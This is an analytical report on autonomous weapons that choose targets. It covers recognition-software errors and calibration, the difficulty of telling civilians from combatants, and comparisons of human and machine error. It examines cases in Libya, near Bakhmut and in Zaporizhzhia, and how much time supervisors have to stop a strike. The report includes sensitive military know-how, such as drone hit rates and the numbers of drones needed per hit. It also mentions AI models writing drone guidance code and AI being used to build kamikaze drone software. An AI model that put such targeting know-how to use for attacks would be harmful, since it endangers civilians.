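Following a target is also hard when it blends into its surroundings. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI models wrote guidance code for a small drone. The best model's code hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80% of launches. The hit rate fell to 47% when the vehicle was moving at road speed, and to 8% when its colours stood out less. No model's code consistently hit vehicles that had camouflage,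 took evasive action or drove among decoys.

The simulation tested how well AI models write such code, not how well existing weapons work. It marked the right vehicle for the drone in the first camera frame, so the failures came after the choice of target, in a part of the job that people often assume is easy.

Changing how an object looks can fool software in ways that would not fool a person. ARI cites an experiment in which strips of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software confidently classify it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the software consistently labels some civilian vehicles as military. The operator would then see nothing unusual, and the software would flag no error, because it would be working as trained.

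### Scores that overstate accuracy

Changed conditions would be less dangerous if the confidence score fell along with the accuracy, because the weapon would then reject doubtful objects by itself. Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, calibrated software is right about 90 of every 100 objects that it scores at 0.9.

Suppose software is calibrated in a desert, and a user then moves it to a city. It again scores 100 objects at 0.9, but only 60 of them are targets. A threshold of 0.8 lets all 100 through in both places, even though the share of mistakes has risen from 10% to 40%. Engineers often summarise such gaps by sorting the answers into groups with similar scores and computing

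calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − average scoreₖ|

where nₖ is the number of objects in group k and N is the total. If all the city objects belong to one group, the error there is 0.3.

One cause of overconfidence is that many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among only the types they were trained to recognize. A classifier trained only on tanks, launchers and artillery has to put an ice-cream van into one of those classes, and it can give the van a high launcher score simply because the van looks even less like a tank or artillery. Designers can add a "none of these" class or a separate test for unfamiliar objects, but such tests also reject some real targets, especially damaged or camouflaged ones.

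ARI argues that a targeting algorithm in an unfamiliar setting will give confident but wrong answers. This is plausible, but ARI gives no measurements of it for any military system. In Shaya's radar results, the software put unfamiliar images into familiar classes, which comes close to such a measurement, but the results cover its labels and not its confidence scores. How badly calibrated military recognition software becomes in a new theatre is therefore an open question.

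Human Rights Watch adds that people trust statistical inferences more than they should, and that users may be unable to see that the output is unreliable. With an autonomous weapon, no one looks at the output before the strike, and an inflated score that crosses the threshold leads directly to an attack.

### Why people are harder to classify than radars

Recognising a tank or a transmitting air-defence radar is mostly enough to identify a lawful target, because civilians hardly ever own either.

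Detecting people is often easier than determining whether they may be attacked, and a detection provides very little information about the latter. On people who covered at least 96 by 96 pixels, every unmodified detector that Liezenga and colleagues tested scored at least 58% on the strict measure, among the best results in their study.

Under the law, whether a person may be targeted depends on status, conduct and condition. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds put him out of the fight, is no longer a lawful target, although his face and uniform have not changed. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so. A single picture of a man lying in a ditch next to a rifle may not show whether he is a sniper or a casualty. A sharper picture would not necessarily help, because the answer may depend on what he did before the camera arrived.

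*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the sky, which has little clutter, with a street in a war zone, where a child crouching by the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks soldiers can judge such scenes from context and behaviour in a way software cannot.

Software can detect some visible conduct, such as raising one's arms or firing a rifle, and video contains more information about behaviour than a photograph does. But the software has to learn from correctly labelled examples, and even experts may disagree about whether a man is still taking part in the fighting. They may also disagree about lorries and other vehicles whose status depends on their use.

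### The argument that machines would make fewer mistakes

People are not very good at telling targets from civilians either, and some experts think machines could do better. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of such machines in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." He expected them to do a better job than humans.

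The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the argument in more detail in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed. A robot does not have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has better evidence. It also would not attack out of anger, as a soldier might after losing a friend. Arkin also worried that people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He proposed a software component, the "ethical governor", that would block any attack that broke the rules its designers had encoded.

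Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may still be lawful to use where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. The American government told the Geneva meetings in 2018 that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and that uncrewed systems could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

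Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, replied that there is no definition of a civilian that software can use. The law defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and no sensor detects whether someone is a combatant. Telling civilians from combatants in a modern war takes common sense and an understanding of the situation. Sharkey also objected to defending today's weapons by citing abilities that engineers only hope to build.

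Schmitt and Sharkey disagree less than they seem to. A weapon that is very poor at recognising civilians can still be safe to use in a desert where there are none. The absence of civilians justifies using it there, but is no evidence that in a town it would tell civilians from targets better than a soldier would.

Arkin's argument about self-preservation is a good one, but it applies to remotely controlled drones too, because their pilots are in no danger and can also wait before firing. Fear can therefore be removed from the decision while a person still makes it, so letting the machine decide needs a separate justification.

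*Warfare* also suggests that machines might have the advantage of being more open about what they did. It cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a colleague for hurting or killing an innocent person. These figures are alarming, but they measure honesty after the event rather than how often soldiers misidentify people.

### How often people get it wrong

In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. With all the reports in agreement, Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

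The inputs were less independent than they seemed. Everyone was tired and expected the enemy, and the intercepts may have influenced what the snipers thought they saw. A second confirmation from people who have heard the first is like a second sensor that makes the same mistakes. Ramos thinks software could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. His own error leads him to want machines to advise people, but he still opposes letting them make the decision.

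Distance and time do not reliably prevent such errors. In August 2021, American personnel followed a white car around Kabul by drone for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was helping to prepare a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other errors. Nobody in the drone's crew was under fire, which counts against the idea that removing fear removes most of the mistakes.

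Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the American military, found that misidentification was one of the leading causes. Such records show that human error is common enough to take seriously, but they do not give an error rate, because armies seldom record how often troops looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire. Investigators also miss some deaths, particularly where nobody visits the site.

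Direct comparisons between people and software are rare and mostly old. In tests from several years ago, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an exercise in which software identified four of one side's nine attempted feints and the human staff identified three. With so few feints, that difference could easily be luck.

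People did better than the software in one of these comparisons and about equally well in the other. Neither result settles much, because recognition software has changed a great deal since then and neither comparison measured how often people or software mistook a civilian for a target. The software's use in war has not supplied that evidence either. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) judge the public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties to be poor and contested. They point to the American and Israeli war on Iran, in which American forces used decision-support software to help strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40. These totals can't be used to calculate the software's error rate, because they don't separate mistaken identity from harm to people near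 a correctly chosen target. They also don't show what people would have done without the software.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test would give people and software the same scenes, with a realistic mixture of civilian and military objects. It would include places, weather and camouflage absent from the software's training data, because the software performs worse in those conditions. Using only clear photographs of tanks would favour the software, while letting only the people consult intelligence reports would favour the people.

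A fair comparison would also require the analysts and the software to be equally cautious. Suppose that, among 1,000 objects of which 10 are military, analysts find 7 of the military objects and wrongly flag 10 civilian ones. The earlier detector finds 9.5 on average and wrongly flags about 20. It finds more targets but endangers about twice as many civilian objects, so neither is clearly better. Testers should raise the detector's threshold until it also finds only 7, then count the civilian objects it still flags. If there are fewer than 10, the software is better than the analysts at telling military objects from civilian ones.

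Time is harder to equalise in a test of people against machines, because speed is part of the reason for using the machine. The test should give the analyst as much time as the real situation would, even if the software finishes sooner. A person may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so a test that allowed ten minutes would be irrelevant. If the target is a parked lorry, the attacker can often wait, and limiting the analyst to two seconds would cause avoidable errors.

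The realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a person who has the weapon's camera feed and recognition software and can still refuse to attack. Supporters of autonomy tend to compare the software instead with a frightened soldier using his own eyes. If a person with the software makes fewer mistakes than the software alone, better software is an argument for giving it to people rather than letting it select targets by itself. But people may also approve the software's mistakes, so a test has to measure how the two perform together. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing decision-support systems in the same way, with the operators, the command structure and the pace of operations included.

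Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The same is true of praise, so machines and people have to be compared on each task separately. For example, evidence that software sorts satellite pictures well does not show that a small drone's camera can pick out a launcher on a busy road.

An average error rate can hide how the errors are distributed. Different soldiers make different mistakes, and a commander can relieve one who is tired. If a thousand drones run the same software and that software mistakes a common model of van for a launcher, all of them will make that error wherever the van appears. Two systems with the same average error rate could therefore have very different risks of a disaster on a single day.

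A comparison of people and software should count total wrong strikes as well as the rate per attack. Suppose that people attack the wrong object in 10% of strikes and software does so in 5%. If the software's speed lets an armed force go from 100 strikes a day to 300, wrong strikes rise from 10 a day to 15.

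## What happened when such weapons chose targets in war?

Accounts of weapons that use a camera to choose people, vehicles or buildings as targets are much newer than defensive guns such as Phalanx. Three cases have drawn most of the attention: Libya in 2020, the front near Bakhmut in 2024, and the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence is better for each successive case, but important gaps remain even for Zaporizhzhia.

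### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government began an offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, supported by Turkish advisers, ships and drones. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo, reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel added that these autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

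The passage doesn't establish that an AI weapon attacked people on its own, though some news reports treated it as the first known case. The other aircraft in the sentence, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB-2, have remote pilots, and the "or" makes it impossible to tell which kind of drone attacked which convoy. The phrase "remotely engaged" also suggests an operator. A weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one during these attacks.

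Whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone is equally unclear. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which piloted drones and autonomous weapons had together defeated. According to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), the panel implied that soldiers had probably died. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say so for certain. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote about the passage in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and his key sentence, as quoted by the American public broadcaster GPB, began with "If anyone was killed".

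There is little physical evidence. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that the remains of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, which shows that the drone was there but not how it found its target. The date of the attack is also uncertain. News reports placed it in March 2020, but 27 March is when the prime minister announced the offensive, and the panel's account of the campaign gives no date for any Kargu-2 strike. The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a Turkish delivery that the panel identified on 27 May.

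The same table lists a Harpy, identified in April, among the weapons delivered to the government's side. Harpy can certainly select its own targets, so the Kargu-2 may not have been the only autonomous weapon in that war. The account of the campaign does not describe a particular strike by either weapon, with a place, a target profile and a victim.

### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

In the second case, unlike the first, someone says he was involved. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist about a trial two years earlier. Ars Technica and many other outlets then reported the story. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

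People chose the area in advance. Once the mode was on, the drones searched the area and attacked what they found, and nobody could call them back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Because the drones sent back no video, pilots used other drones to check the area afterwards and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this account is accurate, it is a much clearer case than Libya. The people who launched the drones specified an area, and the software decided which objects in it to hit, which counts as target selection under all three definitions.

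But the whole story comes from an interview with one man. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says a manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but it relies on the same interview, and articles based on that interview are not independent sources.

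Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. His interest is a reason to want a second witness, though it doesn't make his story false. Admitting to a test that fits so poorly with his country's stated policy is also a slightly odd way to promote his drones.

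The retellings differ on who did what. Toggweiler writes in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit carried out the attack, whereas Niles writes that the company itself sent the piloted drones to inspect the result.

The inspection also leaves much uncertain. Ten drones took off, but the known results cover only two bodies and a vehicle. Several drones may have hit the same target, missed, found nothing, or hit something the inspection overlooked. Artillery or an ordinary drone could also have killed the two men on that part of the front. Video of each attack would settle this, but the drones sent none.

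The target profile is also unknown. The software may have recognised soldiers and military vehicles, or simply attacked any person and any vehicle. Kokhanovskyy's "everything" suggests the broader profile. If so, sparing civilians depended on choosing an area without them, much as in Schmitt's argument about remote deserts, and the drones would not have distinguished wounded or surrendering soldiers from others.

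Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the trial had shown that keeping people involved works better militarily. That is possible, but Ukraine's rules would also explain why the company has not repeated it, as would a shortage of areas where everything is a fair target. A single trial with ten drones is too small to give a useful error rate.

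### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a group of about six Russian drones approached Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Molniyas, cheap drones that look like model aeroplanes. One was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall nearby and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

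The main account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which is based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to them, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then use its camera to pick its exact target. They said this was most likely a propane tank, because the drone's developers had trained it to recognise such tanks.

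Like the SPICE-250, drones of this type can navigate by comparing what the camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain. Near the destination, the software also looks for the kinds of objects it has learned to recognize. Because both functions use the same camera and computer, the wreckage is harder to interpret.

### What the wreckage shows

Investigators first noticed that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. This practically rules out a pilot steering by radio. It does not by itself show that the drones chose their targets, because an older kind of drone also works without an antenna by flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

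The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for robotics and similar work. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers supply enough of them that they keep turning up in Russian weapons. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

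The Jetson module seems weaker evidence than that. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes an analyst who says the module is used for terminal guidance in another Russian drone, the V2U. A Jetson can compare terrain pictures, follow a target that a person marked, or search for new targets. Finding one shows that the drone could process images on board, but not which of these tasks it performed.

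The module's contents are stronger evidence. Its owners had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian specialists could view the terrain pictures and examine the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Recognition software normally identifies each class of object by a number, and a separate list matches the numbers to names. Anyone who can read that list can see what the developers wanted the drone to find, and a drone flying only to coordinates would not need one.

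The inference depends on both clues. With no link, nobody could have picked out a tank on a screen during the flight, and the list of objects indicates that the software was meant to do it.

The first of two weak points is that the readable module may not have come from the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters the debris of two AI-guided drones that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the modules inside. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", which could mean that drone or another from the same group. The drones were probably alike, but this is an inference from one drone to another. Even before 6 July, Ukrainians had found similar wreckage with a camera, a minicomputer and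 no antenna.

The other problem is that only part of the evidence has been independently confirmed. Nvidia looked at the photographs and confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, but the public account of what was in the memory comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Publishing the list of objects would let outsiders check it.

A list of objects also doesn't show what happened on a particular flight. Only a log could show whether the drone had detected a tank on 6 July, how high the tank scored and whether the score passed the confidence threshold. The officials described pictures and code, but no log. The drone may have already found a tank when it crashed, or it may still have been searching.

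### Why the three people died

The drone was heading for the petrol station but failed to navigate round a building. Nothing suggests that the software misidentified Bubynets or the two men as a propane tank, or that it had selected them at all.

The strike therefore isn't a false positive in the sense that the recognition tests measure, and it isn't evidence that such software confuses people with targets. It isn't evidence of good target selection either, since piloted drones and drones that fly to coordinates also hit walls. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which can be true even though the drone never chose whom to kill.

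Autonomy may still have contributed. A pilot watching the video might have seen the wall in time, or seen people and turned away. But the operators were attacking a petrol station in a city, and there is little reason to think a pilot under the same orders would have called off the attack. If the software had worked perfectly, it would have steered explosives into a propane tank with people close by, and the death toll could easily have been higher.

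Ukrainian air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A propane tank at an ordinary petrol station is a civilian object even if the software recognises it correctly. If the officials are right, the worst error was in the target profile, which people set, and this is where the case differs most from the usual worry about autonomous weapons.

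### How much did the drone choose?

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", though the two men may well agree on the facts.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) sides with Minaiev in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This omits that they had also selected a petrol station. A Russian lawyer could argue that the propane tanks at one named petrol station are a specific target group, like the tank formation in the American directive, and that the software only chose an aim point within it.

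Whether that argument works depends on how the software limited its search. If it would accept a propane tank only within the station's boundaries, people had made nearly all of the choice, and the drone was not much more autonomous than a bomb that steers for the middle of a building. If it would have accepted any propane tank near the end of its route, including one behind somebody's house, it was choosing among objects that no person had considered. Neither Kramer nor Meduza reports that the search was limited to the station. The code might show whether it was, which would be more informative than the make of the chip.

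Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality may mean that the developers trained the software on simulated scenes. If so, a real street in Zaporizhzhia was new to it, and recognition software tends to do much worse in places unlike those in its training images. Nobody outside Russia knows how often these drones pick the wrong object. Kramer and Meduza report that Russia has tested them in the city since May, sending them in waves, so there may now be enough wrecks and craters for a rough estimate.

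Ukraine is also testing weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said in July that the tests were taking place in Russian-annexed Crimea. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze attack drones, according to a Guardian briefing that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites. The AI helped people write the program, which is different from an AI model flying the drone. Such help makes this software easier to produce, but the report alone is not enough to establish whose code was on the Molniya.

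### Drones that only hold a lock

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine have only "last mile" autonomy, in which a pilot marks the target and the software finishes the attack. According to Meduza, until now this final stage was the only one in which either side used machine vision on a large scale. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that drones on both sides sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone.

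These drones are semi-autonomous. Smith examined several such systems in March 2026 for *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* and found that they could already navigate by themselves and finish a strike under jamming, but still needed a person to choose the target. He thinks the remaining gap to full autonomy is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. He is probably right about the engineering, since a drone with a camera, a computer and recognition software mainly needs different code to start searching for targets. Searching well is harder than tracking, however, because the software has to tell a launcher from everything else in the landscape rather than find again an object it saw a thirtieth of a second ago.

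The best-known estimate of what last-stage guidance achieves comes from Bondar. In a CSIS report of March 2025, she put the success rate of ordinary piloted drones at 10% to 20%, and that of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70% to 80%. Taking the middle of each range, a unit would need on average about seven ordinary drones for one hit, but only 1.3 of the others. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the number of drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit is

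n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the success rate of a single drone. Rounded up, this gives 15 drones at 15% and 2 at 75%.

That is a very large saving, and it explains why both armies want the technology whatever diplomats decide. But the figures are wartime estimates, not from a controlled trial. Much of the gain presumably comes from flying through jamming, so it should be smaller where there is little jamming. It should also shrink against targets that move or blend into their surroundings, as the hit rate did in Anthropic's simulation.

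Bondar's figures measure how often a drone reaches the target it was sent to attack, so they can't be used to judge how well drones like the Molniya choose targets.

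## Does a supervisor have time to stop a wrong strike?

A supervisor has to notice which target the weapon has selected, work out whether it is the wrong one and send the order to stop, all before the weapon strikes.

### The time budget

When a weapon defends against a missile, the missile's arrival sets the deadline:

time left for a person = distance ÷ speed − time to detect and classify − time the defence needs to act

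Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 15 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in under 17.

The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the radar and computer take 5 seconds to confirm and classify the track, and the ship has to launch its interceptor at least 10 seconds before impact. That leaves a person 35 seconds against the slower missile and 1.7 seconds against the faster one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the person's time to about a twentieth, because the equipment still needs the same 15 seconds.

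Earlier detection would help, but the horizon limits it. The radar would have to detect the faster missile 45 kilometres away to give a person 35 seconds. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres only within about 28 kilometres.

A person can do little in 1.7 seconds. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites studies in which drivers taking back control from automated cars could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening around them when they had less than about three seconds.

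When time runs out, a ship that needs human approval to fire holds its fire and the missile may hit it, while a ship using supervision fires. That is a good reason to use supervision against missiles, but it means people make their most useful decisions beforehand, when they choose which speeds and courses count as threatening and when to switch the weapon to automatic.

### The Tornado shot down in 2003

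Early on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery, a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down the second jet. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its radar display indicating an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent a radio query to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. The track now met all the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired, following its rules for self-defence.

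The symbol showed the Patriot crew that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but not why. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado happened to match them as it began its descent. Iraq fired no such missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

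The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, but the inquiry is the better source because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The Times also gives 60 seconds, and places the jet 16 miles away, "one minute's flying time". That would mean a speed of 960 miles an hour, implausibly fast for a Tornado descending to its base, so the distance is probably rough.

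The Patriot crew had a minute, far longer than the faster missile allowed in the ship example. They did not question the symbol in that time, partly because the army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It had also focused their training on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked wider information about aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that better information would have made the crew more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

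The radio query failed at both ends. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. If its equipment had no power, the Tornado might not have answered that query either.

According to the inquiry, if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped because new information was about to arrive. An extra half-minute looking at the same symbol would have been much less useful.

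"Autonomous" has two meanings in the reports on this case. The British inquiry listed the battery's autonomous operation as a contributing factor, meaning that it was working without its normal connections to other units. A 2003 American army briefing warned against "autonomous fire units", apparently in the same sense. It separately recommended operating Patriots manually instead of automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also acknowledged that the system had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises and tests.

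According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot missile systems had been given too much autonomy in the 2003 Iraq war and that the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in that war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two were against friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

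The panel's advice to give troops a greater role is sensible, but it would not have been enough for this crew, who had already made the decision to launch. They also needed a second source of information, and training that allowed them to doubt the first. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reported that a coroner called Williams's death "entirely avoidable". The inquiry's findings support that view, since most of the failures happened before the minute began.

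### A thousand decisions an hour

Reviewers can also run out of time when there are too many targets, even if no single one is urgent. In discussions of military AI, people often cite an American goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

The figure comes from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. Probasco wrote that army leaders "hope" to use the system to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, so the goal is not 1,000 strikes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco's research centre, CSET, as calling this the "ultimate goal".

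Later accounts make the rate of 1,000 an hour sound more like an achievement. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, confirmed that the military had reached it. But the website quotes Cooper as saying only that processes which used to take hours or days now take seconds, which doesn't show that anybody ran them 1,000 times an hour.

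Probasco also reported that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is a separate result, and Probasco does not claim that those 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour. If they did, and shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In general,

seconds per check = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ (decisions per hour × checks per decision)

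If two people have to check every target, each reviewer has 36 seconds per target instead of 72. If one commander has to approve every target, they have 3.6 seconds for each, however large the staff is. Giving every target ten minutes of one person's attention would take 167 reviewers.

Reviewers can do better by spending their time unevenly. Suppose they dismiss 900 of the 1,000 candidates in 10 seconds each. Twenty people would then have 10.5 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if the wrong targets are among the 100 that get the longer review.

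The tempo in Iran was high, but well below 1,000 targets an hour. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Twenty reviewers sharing the work could have spent almost half an hour on each target, and staffs had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The total therefore does not show that reviewers had only seconds per target, although they may have been much more rushed in some hours than in others.

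How much the time helps depends on what reviewers can examine. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that someone reviewing an AI-generated list during an operation can catch obvious errors but can't go through all the intelligence behind it. This seems right for a 72-second review. Even half an hour may not help if the target file is out of date. A preliminary investigation reportedly found that outdated information led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

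### AI that starts the process

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the American services follow when choosing and attacking targets. It did not publish the text. Bloomberg reported on it on 25 June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarised that report. Under existing procedures, a person starts each action. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

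Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words don't establish this, because an AI system could initiate a satellite search or add a building to a list of candidates while a person still had to approve any attack. If the system could also initiate the attack, human supervision would have replaced human approval. The unpublished text may specify which actions are meant.

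The US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) says the service's own targeting doctrine, released on 1 May, incorporates updates from the joint version, including 50 revised definitions. The summary mentions new requirements for reducing civilian harm but not AI, so it officially confirms that the joint doctrine changed but does not confirm the part about AI.

According to Amoussou, a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force. This can be true of today's tools while the doctrine prepares for different ones. Wondrasek also quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

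When the machine starts the process, the supervisor has less time to judge the target, even if the deadline stays the same. An analyst who ordered a search for a rocket launcher already knows why the army suspects one is there and what else is nearby. A supervisor who receives an alert about a launcher has to learn all of that first. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

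The American directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, which addresses part of this problem. Its example, included in Scharre's annotated edition (2023), is a display that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A good display helps operators understand an alert faster, but it cannot show facts that the system never collected.

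### When the link fails

A supervisor who is not beside the weapon also needs a working radio link to receive its sensor data and send the order to stop. If jamming blocks either signal, a supervised weapon continues its attack, because it stops only when ordered to. The supervisor may have several minutes left and know for certain that the target is a school bus, but be unable to stop the strike.

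When the link works, a person can prevent a wrong strike whether the weapon requires approval or is only supervised. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon that requires approval holds its fire, but a supervised weapon can still strike, and the supervisor cannot stop it.

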